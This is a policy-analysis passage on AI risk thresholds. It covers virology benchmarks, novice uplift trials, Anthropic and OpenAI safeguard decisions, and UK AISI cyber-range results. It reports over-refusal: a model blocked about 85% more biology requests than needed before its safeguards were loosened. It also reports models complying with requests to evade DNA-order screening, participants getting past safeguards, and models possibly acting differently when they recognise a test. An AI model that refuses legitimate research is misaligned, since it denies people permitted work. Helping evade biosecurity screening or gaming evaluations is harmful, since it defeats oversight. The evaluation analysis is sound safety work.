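The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released in April 2025. Each question describes a laboratory experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* explains that they looked for knowledge that matters in practice but is hard to find through a web search. The full test has 279 questions, 172 of which need images, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

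Each question comes with four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones and none of the false ones. Someone guessing at random would get a four-statement question right 1 time in 16, and a ten-statement question about 1 time in 1,000. The virologists had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except AI or a colleague. They averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the leading model did better than 94% of the virologists.

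Scores have kept rising. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 48%, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives that model 58%. Anthropic had just updated the software it uses to run the test, and its before-and-after figures show that such a change can affect which models exceed a pass mark. Claude Opus 5 scored 59% with the old set-up and 55% with the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 56% to 59%. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, but a law with a cut-off of 57% would have caught only Opus 5 under the old set-up and only Mythos 5 under the new one.

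Anthropic uses virologists' average score as its threshold for a notable result on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Its recent models score more than twice that average, so the threshold no longer distinguishes between them.

Two older benchmarks have aged in much the same way. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), from 2024, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, its makers asked about knowledge that tends to accompany hazardous knowledge. GPT-4 already answered about 82% of the biology questions correctly, which left later models little room to improve. LAB-Bench, released the same year by the research organisation FutureHouse, covers ordinary research skills such as reading figures and finding errors in protocols. It stayed useful for longer, and the best of the 2025 models in Zhang and colleagues' study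 scored 60.5%. OpenAI still ran an open-ended version of the protocol questions in October 2026, according to its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), but Anthropic used neither benchmark to judge the weapons risk of Mythos 5.1.

A high score on biology and chemistry tests shows that a model has knowledge that used to be scarce, but not whether an untrained person could use it.

### Trials with people

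Uplift trials address that gap by comparing people who have a model with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory, run for the research group Active Site. Zhang and colleagues tested novices on computer-based tasks. The table compares these two trials with three earlier ones, by the research institute RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic, in which people wrote plans or answered questions.

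| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Outcome | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | A dozen or so small teams playing attackers | Internet, with or without a chatbot | Experts rated the teams' plans about equally viable | No statistically significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students | Internet, with or without GPT-4 | Accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students | Not statistically significant |
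| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 to 10 people per group | Internet, with or without Claude Opus 4, safeguards off | Plans scored 63% with the model and 25% without | About 13 points either way for each group |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet, with or without leading models | 5.2% finished the core laboratory tasks with AI and 6.6% without | Ratio of 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62 |
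| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet, with or without leading models | Accuracy of about 17% with AI and 5% without | Odds ratio of 4.16, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87 |

The two trials from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested are long obsolete. They also show how easily a small trial can miss a real effect. GPT-4 may have helped the biologists in OpenAI's trial, but each group had only about 25 of them, too few to tell.

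Anthropic's trial found a much larger effect. Participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those without. This was well below the fivefold increase that Anthropic had estimated would mean significant extra risk, but it was high enough to worry the company, and the groups were too small for it to be confident of the true figure.

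#### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues' volunteers were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025 they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts, working on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus and had safety training and a well-stocked laboratory, but nobody told them how to do the tasks. Half could use the internet but not AI, and the rest could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

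Only nine people finished the three core tasks, four with AI and five without. The 95% interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had designed the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. They later calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds.

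The other measures mostly favoured AI. In the AI group, 69% kept cells growing, compared with 55% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. Still, because nearly all of these measures favoured AI, a modest benefit seems likelier to me than none.

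#### At a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested two groups of novices. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI, while 47 with scientific and programming experience typically did one longer task each. Novices had up to 13 hours for some tasks. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to 17%, a large effect and an increase by a factor of about 3.4. The study's headline figure, that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds.

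On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, which put them ahead of the virologists. The virologists had at most half an hour for each question, so the comparison is a little unfair to them. AI gave no advantage on a long virology design task, where novices scored 53% with it and 58% without. The researchers think this is because they had given everyone the key scientific paper. If so, models help novices partly by helping them find the right source, and a trial that supplies the source will understate the danger.

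Almost 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past the models' safeguards. This reflects the safeguards of mid-2025 more than those in use now, but it shows that the capabilities measured with safeguards off may be close to what the public can get.

### Why high scores and small effects can both be true

A written test gives the model information that a novice in a laboratory may fail to provide. A VCT question describes the problem in a virologist's vocabulary, includes the relevant facts and lists the possible answers. A novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, and judge whether the model's reply makes sense. Novices often do this badly. On a molecular biology test in Zhang and colleagues' study, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with access to AI scored 25%. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never gave a model an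 image, although the work includes judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

Some laboratory skill is also physical. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any individual model, presumably because copying someone's hand movements is easier than following a description of them. Heavier users of AI did no better at growing cells than lighter users. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the group without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

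The models also made mistakes in the DNA assembly task, often giving participants wrong sequences or recommending the wrong materials. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner but was no more likely to ask for the right ones.

A large relative effect is easy to miss when success is rare. Suppose 3 in 100 novices could finish the work alone and 6 in 100 could finish it with Larch, the hypothetical virology model. In a trial with 75 people in each group, we would expect about two successes without Larch and four or five with it. Chance alone often produces a gap that size, so a newspaper could truthfully report that the trial found no significant difference, even if Larch had doubled the success rate.

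So the benchmark probably overstates how much a novice gains, and the laboratory trial may well understate it. Hong and colleagues say this too, and warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

#### How quickly a trial goes out of date

The laboratory trial began in June 2025 with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. The results came out in February 2026. Two months later, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview that included a new trial in which people wrote virology protocols. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the card, participants using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

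Written protocols aren't laboratory work, so this doesn't show that Hong and colleagues would get a different answer today. But better models and more practice would probably reduce two of the obstacles they found, wrong DNA sequences and novices who don't know how to use a model. Poor manual skill in the lab will probably remain a problem for longer. A regulator that relied on the 2025 trial in late 2026 would have good evidence, but about older models than the ones it needs to assess.

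### Safeguards without proof of danger

Anthropic and OpenAI both acted before any trial had proved that their models were dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on filters against weapons questions and tighter security against theft, together called AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic described this as "a precautionary decision", made because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. Its policy at the time required more protections if a model reached the threshold or if Anthropic had not yet established that the model was far enough below it. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic could act quickly because it had started preparing the protections before any model needed them.

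OpenAI soon did much the same. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI executives expected coming models to reach the High level for biology. The next month, OpenAI applied that level to ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and carry out tasks, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It reasoned the same way about cyberattacks when it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra.

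#### Who has to prove what

A regulator that wants to restrict a product normally has to show that the product is dangerous. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, the developer instead has to show that its model is safe enough, so the same evidence can lead to the opposite decision.

Suppose a regulator will tolerate a model that at most doubles a novice's chance of success on a typical laboratory task. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate of that factor ranged from 0.74 to 2.62. If the regulator had to prove danger, it couldn't, because most of that range is below 2, and the model would be released without extra safeguards. If the company had to prove safety, it couldn't either, because the range extends above 2, and the model would be released with extra safeguards. The earlier worked example on yearly risk used a much tighter limit, a factor of 1.2, and the trial couldn't show whether the models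 were above or below it.

The burden of proof also affects how large a trial a company would want. If someone else must prove danger, a small trial suits the company, because wide margins of error hide most effects. Those wide margins count against the company if it must rule danger out, so it has a reason to pay for a bigger trial. This incentive to find out more seems to me the best argument for writing the rule into law. A company can also keep the safeguards and skip the trial.

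The burden of these safeguards falls largely on legitimate researchers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model blocked about 85% fewer biology requests after Anthropic changed its safeguards in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. Anthropic therefore judged most of the earlier blocks unnecessary. The model still blocked dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for a version with looser safeguards, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), but this helps established laboratories more than individual students.

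A precaution of this kind is also hard to reverse. Once models beat experts on every available knowledge test, those tests can no longer show that a new model is below the threshold. For this reason, the lower threshold has largely stopped affecting decisions, and attention has moved to the upper one.

### The upper threshold in 2026

By late 2026, both companies treated their leading models as past the lower threshold, which covers help with known weapons, but not the upper one, which covers new weapons. OpenAI rated both of its GPT-6.2 models High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for High and Critical.

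Anthropic has found it increasingly hard to judge whether its models fall below the upper threshold. In June 2026, it decided that Mythos 5 did, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and on Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an update to the threshold's definition among recent changes.

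Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 depended more on people's experience with the model than on its automated scores. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on Anthropic's two long virology tasks, above the company's line of 0.80 for notable ability. On a test of designing RNA sequences, it matched the best of 57 people from the American job market for machine learning in biology. The sequences were unpublished, so the model couldn't have remembered the answers. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model couldn't replace a world-leading specialist, mainly because people who had worked with it found that it rarely had new ideas, made overoptimistic plans and was wrong in ways that only an expert would notice.

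Those reports came from small groups. Experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert gave any model a 4. With so few raters, a different expert or better prompts could change the results considerably.

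Anthropic also ran an exercise in which biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. On every measure, the best team of generalists beat a team that included a specialist. Seven of the nine participants who answered thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but every team had the model, so there was no comparison group to test this.

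In November, Anthropic again classified its newest model, Mythos 5.2, as below the upper threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of a similar exercise. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. The question is fair, because without an answer outsiders can't tell whether the model was close to the threshold, and Anthropic could explain away a higher number next time.

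Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below this threshold "with some uncertainty", but still restricted a wider range of biology than it does for weaker models. Those restrictions matter more for public safety than how the model is classified. A law that imposed duties only on models classified as above the threshold would not have required them.

Outside testing of an OpenAI model gave similar results. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in biology performance but no sudden jump. Its most important finding was that an early version of the model, with the external filters off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading the screening of DNA orders. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused all of them.

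Developers are also trying harder tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics and asked the model to predict whether each experiment would support a hypothesis. This comes closer to testing the judgement that experts found lacking in Mythos 5.1. But the test has only 21 results, so it could be some time before anyone knows what a good score means.

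### Chemical, radiological and nuclear risks

Chemistry gets much less attention than biology. WMDP has about three times as many biology questions as chemistry questions, and all the automated weapons tests in the Mythos 5.1 card cover biology. The card's chemical assessment relied on red-teaming.

One reason is that a virus can spread from a single release, whereas a chemical agent harms only the people directly exposed to it, so an attacker who wants mass casualties needs a large quantity and a way to deliver it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and its own plant, yet its 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo underground killed 14 people, far fewer than would die in the catastrophes these thresholds are meant to prevent. Another reason may be that Anthropic and OpenAI both put biology and chemistry under one heading in their thresholds, so once a biology result has triggered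 the safeguards, a chemistry test is unlikely to change the decision. The drawback is that nobody learns much about chemistry, even though the disagreement among three experts over Mythos 5.1 shows that there is much to learn.

Testing AI models for radiological and nuclear risks is mostly left to governments. US law treats nuclear weapon designs as secret no matter who comes up with them, so a company can't simply write test questions and an answer key and hire people to grade the responses. Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US Department of Energy agency responsible for the nuclear arsenal, which tests its models for such knowledge. Anthropic doesn't publish the results, but in August 2025 it described a filter the two had built together that distinguished worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests.

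Secrecy about nuclear and radiological tests probably harms the public less than secrecy about biology tests. The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the material, which states guard closely and a chatbot can't supply. Radioactive sources are easier to find, in hospitals for example, but a device that spread them would probably kill far fewer people than an epidemic. Secrecy is a bigger problem for European regulators, because a company reporting on nuclear risks may be able to tell the AI Office only that an American agency has tested its model, not what the agency found.

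### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment would test whether benchmark scores predict how much a model helps people in the laboratory. Researchers could repeat the laboratory trial with models that score, for example, 25%, 45% and 60% on the VCT, and with a group that has only the internet. If people got further with each better-scoring model, a regulator could use the score as a rough stand-in for danger. If the 60% model helped no more than the 25% one, the regulator should look for another test. No published trial has made this comparison in a laboratory.

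Such a trial would have to be large. If 6.6% of people working without AI finish, as in Hong and colleagues' trial, researchers would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, by the standard formula. For the same chance of detecting a rise by a factor of 1.2, they would need about 6,000 in each group. Researchers are unlikely to recruit 12,000 volunteers for eight weeks of laboratory work.

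Researchers can get a clearer answer more cheaply by measuring how far each person gets instead of only counting those who finish. Most of Hong and colleagues' evidence that AI helped came from measuring progress this way. Researchers can also recruit people with some training. More of them would finish, so a smaller trial could detect the same relative effect, and they are closer to the people with "basic technical backgrounds" described in Anthropic's lower threshold. Testing the upper threshold would require working scientists as volunteers, with some teams doing the same task without the model.

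Even an efficient trial would be too slow to run before each release. SecureBio had 18 days between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report. A realistic arrangement would be to run a large laboratory trial every year or so and, in between, use quick benchmarks calibrated against the latest trial. The regulator would announce beforehand what size of effect it needed to see or rule out, and who had to prove it.

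Some of the uncertainty would remain. Hong and colleagues gave their volunteers a stocked laboratory, a harmless virus and an hourly wage. A real attacker would have to find equipment and materials without attracting attention, and no ethics board would approve a trial to measure how many people could do this.

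## Where to draw the line for cyber capabilities

Cyber tests can reproduce the feared harm much more closely than biology tests can. Testers can build a copy of a company's network and let a model attack it, whereas they can't release a virus to see how far it spreads. But the results go out of date within months. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a weakly defended company for the first time. By December, two models had taken over a well-defended network that the institute had expected to withstand attacks for much longer.

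### From puzzles to simulated networks

Early cyber benchmarks were collections of *capture-the-flag* puzzles, in which a model must exploit a flaw in a small system to retrieve hidden text. Cybench, the 2024 benchmark that SaferAI showed to its experts, has 40 of them. Puzzles are easy to run and score, but models have improved too fast for any score to serve as a lasting threshold. One OpenAI model scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and another scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). No model could complete AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

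Each puzzle tests one skill, whereas a real attack can take dozens of steps in the right order. A *cyber range* is a simulated network on which the model has to carry out the whole sequence, keep track of what it has found and recover from dead ends. A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time and cannot retry would complete a 32-step attack about 19% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to about 72%. Real models can retry a failed step, so the true figures will differ, but the calculation helps explain why a small improvement on puzzles can lead to a sudden jump in success on a range.

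AISI's newest range also adds serious defences.

| Test | What the model faces | Defences | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag puzzles | One flaw at a time | Few or none | Mythos Preview: 73% at expert level |
| The Last Ones | A 32-step attack on a small company network, about 20 hours' work for a person | Weak, with a deliberate way in | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 |
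| Zero Energy | A company network in three separate parts, with no deliberate way in | Strong controls and automated protection, but nobody responding to alarms | GPT-5.6 Sol: none. GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs. GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

### The institute's results in 2026

Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones range, compared with 16 for the next best model. It failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which imitates a site with industrial equipment. A later version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed Cooling Tower, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed one of the ranges, and that AISI concluded the gains were not limited to one model family.

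A cyber threshold has to state how many attempts the model gets and the budget for them, because an attacker can try again after failing. At a success rate of 30%, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. A rule that restricted models only if they succeeded in most of their attempts would have restricted the later version of Mythos Preview but not the April one.

AISI has also shortened its estimate of how long these abilities take to double, from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026, according to gentic.news. The revision raises the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold.

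AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range with the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The range imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI gave the model only a goal, which was to gain administrator control of the research systems. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run without human help.

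GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

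#### The conditions

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several other conditions that made the task easier. Automated protection was running, but no security team or AI system was responding to alarms. A network setup error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the externally facing machines. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates.

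The missing security team probably matters most. Over a 15-hour run, staff would have a long time to notice something odd and disconnect a machine. Many small organisations have nobody watching at night, and their networks are less well protected than Zero Energy. The setup error makes it hard to know whether the models could have got in from outside, but it doesn't explain why the two Astra models succeeded on a network where GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

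Other conditions may have led AISI to underestimate the danger. The institute thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a person guiding the model could improve the results, and it didn't test how much the models would help a human attacker. Zero Energy was small and tidy. Real networks have cloud services, forgotten old machines and employees who click on malicious links, which could make them harder or easier to attack.

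### What this shows about OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI rates a model Critical for cyber if it can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model is also rated Critical if, told only what to achieve, it can plan a new kind of attack on "hardened targets" and carry it out from start to finish.

Zero Energy is good evidence on the condition about whole attacks. The target was hardened, and the models were given only a goal. To reach it, they did original security research, including building their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. That seems right, though it requires counting a network without a security team as "hardened".

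The range is a much weaker test of whether a model can find unknown flaws in many critical systems. Twelve successes on one network show that a model is reliable on that network, but not how many others it could attack successfully. A bank, a power station and a hospital use different equipment, and Zero Energy contained none of the machinery whose failure would kill people.

For that condition, the main evidence came from OpenAI's own tests in August. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra scored 39% on the new version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it found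 unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security company Irregular, reports a similar but more qualified result. In challenges set on real software and hardware, Astra solved 39% of the hard ones, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any at the top level of difficulty. Whether that amounts to "all severity levels" in "many" systems depends on how one reads those terms.

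OpenAI's two levels are also harder to tell apart than they look. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, the lower level, High, would cover models able to "develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems". A model at either level could therefore find unknown flaws in well-defended systems. Critical differs mainly in how many systems the model can do this to and how little help it needs, and OpenAI has put no figure on either.

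Critical is also the highest level on the scale. GPT-6.2 Astra did the same job as GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy for less than half the cost, which matters to anyone planning many attacks, but both models have the same rating. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Unless the new version adds a level or measures something else, the cyber rating can't distinguish between future models that all exceed the Critical threshold.

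#### How OpenAI released the model

OpenAI at first restricted the use of Astra inside the company, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all work in which the model used tools, and required new versions to pass an alignment test before staff could use them. It later gave more employees access.

When Astra went on general sale on 3 September, OpenAI held back its most advanced cyber abilities. A small group of testers got them first, and organisations in the Daybreak Blue access programme were to follow. The public version won't write working demonstrations of an attack, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get round its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the model didn't refuse them all, OpenAI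 also uses separate filters and monitors accounts. It warned customers that these protections would sometimes block legitimate security work.

### Why the line is hard to place

Defenders find flaws with the same skills that attackers use. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI used frontier models to look for mistakes in the set-up of its own cloud systems. Almost every organisation with a computer could use help finding its own weak points, whereas instructions for making a biological virus more lethal have few defensive uses outside specialised laboratories. A strict cyber threshold would therefore delay many more useful projects than a strict biology threshold.

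Defenders also respond to new models. After AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organisations to reassess their risks. The NCSC advised them to expose fewer systems to the internet and install urgent updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If enough organisations did this, the model would become less dangerous without any change to its test scores.

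Defenders may take time to catch up with attackers in using AI. Software makers issued updates at record rates in the summer of 2026, but NCSC official Dave Chismon warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes a stranger's server, while a hospital that lets an agent rearrange its network could lose access to patient records.

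How much harm a model does also depends on who can use it. Up to September, the NCSC had not seen attacks rise in line with the large number of updates. In November it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). OpenAI had released Astra that month, but the NCSC attributed the rise to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", and found that attackers were using already known weaknesses. A weaker model that many people can use can do more damage than a Critical one behind good filters, and a threshold that covers only the most capable models will miss it.

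Any restriction would also work only until open models catch up. Their cyber performance was about four months behind that of the leading closed models overall and about seven months behind on The Last Ones, according to AISI results in The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A long range test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 and $1.19 with the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the gap stays the same, an open model as good as the first Astra would appear between January and April 2027. The gap could be wider for harder tasks, and AISI measured it on ranges without active defenders. Still, a government considering restrictions on a model like Astra should probably expect them to work for months rather than years.

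### A fixed line

The simplest response is to choose a level of ability and keep it. A regulator could, for example, require extra safeguards for any model able to take over Zero Energy without help. Developers would know what to expect, and nobody could quietly raise the line when a profitable model approached it.

A shared line would also make companies' decisions easier to compare. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from the public although its policy has no cyber threshold. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), sceptics accused the company of exaggerating the danger, pointing out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. With a common test and cut-off, outsiders could at least have seen whether both models fell on the same side of the line.

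But a fixed line soon stops distinguishing between models. A rule based on completing The Last Ones would have singled out one model in April, whereas every leading model would probably exceed it now. The ability is still dangerous, so this is no reason to drop the safeguards, but the line can no longer help a regulator decide which new models need more than the usual protections. Once an open model crosses it too, restricting another closed model of the same ability adds little protection. Limits on marginal risk have the same baseline problem.

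A threshold described in words would last longer than one tied to a particular cyber range. "Can take over a well-defended company network without human help" will still be meaningful when the Zero Energy range is obsolete. But someone would have to decide every year or so what counts as well defended.

### A line relative to current defences

A regulator could instead test whether a model can beat organisations' current defences. Suppose it keeps a test network that copies a typical hospital's, updates it twice a year, and restricts any model with more than a one in ten chance of taking it over. In January, a new model succeeds in eight attempts out of ten. By the following January, hospitals have fixed the flaws it relied on, and the model fails every time on the updated test network, so the regulator can relax the restrictions.

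This approach follows the actual danger and allows precautions to be lifted that would otherwise be permanent. Testing would also be affordable. Testers would need 29 failures in a row to show with 95% confidence that the model's chance of success is below one in ten. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, those runs would take about $5,000 in model use. A laboratory trial in biology could need thousands of volunteers to answer a comparable question.

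The main difficulty is choosing whose defences the test range should copy. If the regulator picks a small clinic that hasn't updated its software for a year, nearly every current model will be over the line, including some that anyone can download. If it picks a large bank, a model that could shut down hundreds of clinics might fall under it. Building a separate range for each important sector would be fairer but a lot of work, since Zero Energy alone took five months to build and the models beat it the first time AISI tested them on it. Developers would also find it hard to plan, because a model that was under the line when training began might be over it by release if defences had weakened.

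For these reasons, current defences are a poor basis for deciding when duties begin, but a good one for deciding when to relax them.

### Access for defenders first

Staged access makes the exact position of the line less important. When a model crosses it, people who protect important systems can use the model before everyone else to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. If the threshold is set slightly too low, the public waits somewhat longer for the model, but defenders can use it in the meantime.

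In April, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to defensive partners under Project Glasswing, according to Airbus Protect (2026). Anthropic put more than $100 million into the effort. The American government's arrangement for models that pass its classified benchmark follows the same logic, as did the limited preview of GPT-5.6.

OpenAI instead released Astra to the public and used filters to withhold only certain advanced abilities. This let far more people use Astra for ordinary work, but defenders keep their head start only while the filters work. If someone finds a reliable way around them, attackers get the advanced abilities the same day. Keeping the whole model from the public avoids that risk, though a thief could still steal it or a careless partner could leak it.

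Another problem is that some defenders won't have early access. A large bank can join a trial programme, but a village water company probably can't, and an attacker who is shut out of the bank may target the water company instead. Security firms can use the models on their clients' behalf, but this helps only organisations that can afford to hire them. In November, SpecterOps, which had helped AISI build Zero Energy, joined OpenAI's partner network to offer authorised testing with OpenAI's cyber models (SpecterOps, 2026).

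A head start for defenders is also useless if nobody fixes the flaws the model finds. A software maker might write a patch in two days, but a hospital may take three months to install it because it first has to check that its scanners still work. In its September announcement, OpenAI promised wider defensive access later but gave no date or condition. A better rule would tie each stage of release to progress on defence, for example by requiring that most hospitals and power companies have patched the worst flaws before the advanced abilities become generally available.

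The regulator could combine this with a fixed description of the capability that starts the process, and use an updated range to decide when to widen access. The arrangement would also need an end date, because keeping a closed model from honest users protects almost nobody once an open model has the same capabilities. At that point, hospitals that still haven't installed their updates need help more urgently than they need another access rule.

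## How far a test result can be relied on

Biology and cyber thresholds are only as reliable as the scores that testers compare with them. A score can mislead by chance, and running more tasks reduces that risk. More tasks don't help if they measure the wrong ability, if the testers didn't draw out the model's full ability, if the model saw the answers in training, or if it acts differently because it recognises a test.

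### Luck

Suppose a model solves 22 of 50 hacking tasks, or 44%, and legal duties begin at 50%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 58%, so the model's true success rate could be far below the threshold or clearly above it.

Many real tests are smaller. AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a small company, in 3 of 10 attempts. The interval for that result runs from about 11% to 60%. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10, but if two models each had a true success rate of 45%, their results would still differ by at least three successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The result is more informative for GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer of the two OpenAI models that beat the harder Zero Energy network. It succeeded in all 12 runs there, so its true success rate is roughly 78% or higher, with 95% confidence.

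It takes many attempts to show that a model almost never gives dangerous answers. If a model gives none in 300 independent attempts, its true rate is probably below 1%, since a model with a 1% rate would get through all 300 only about 5% of the time. But if people made a million such requests a year, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 10,000 dangerous answers. Rewording one request 300 times also doesn't give 300 independent attempts.

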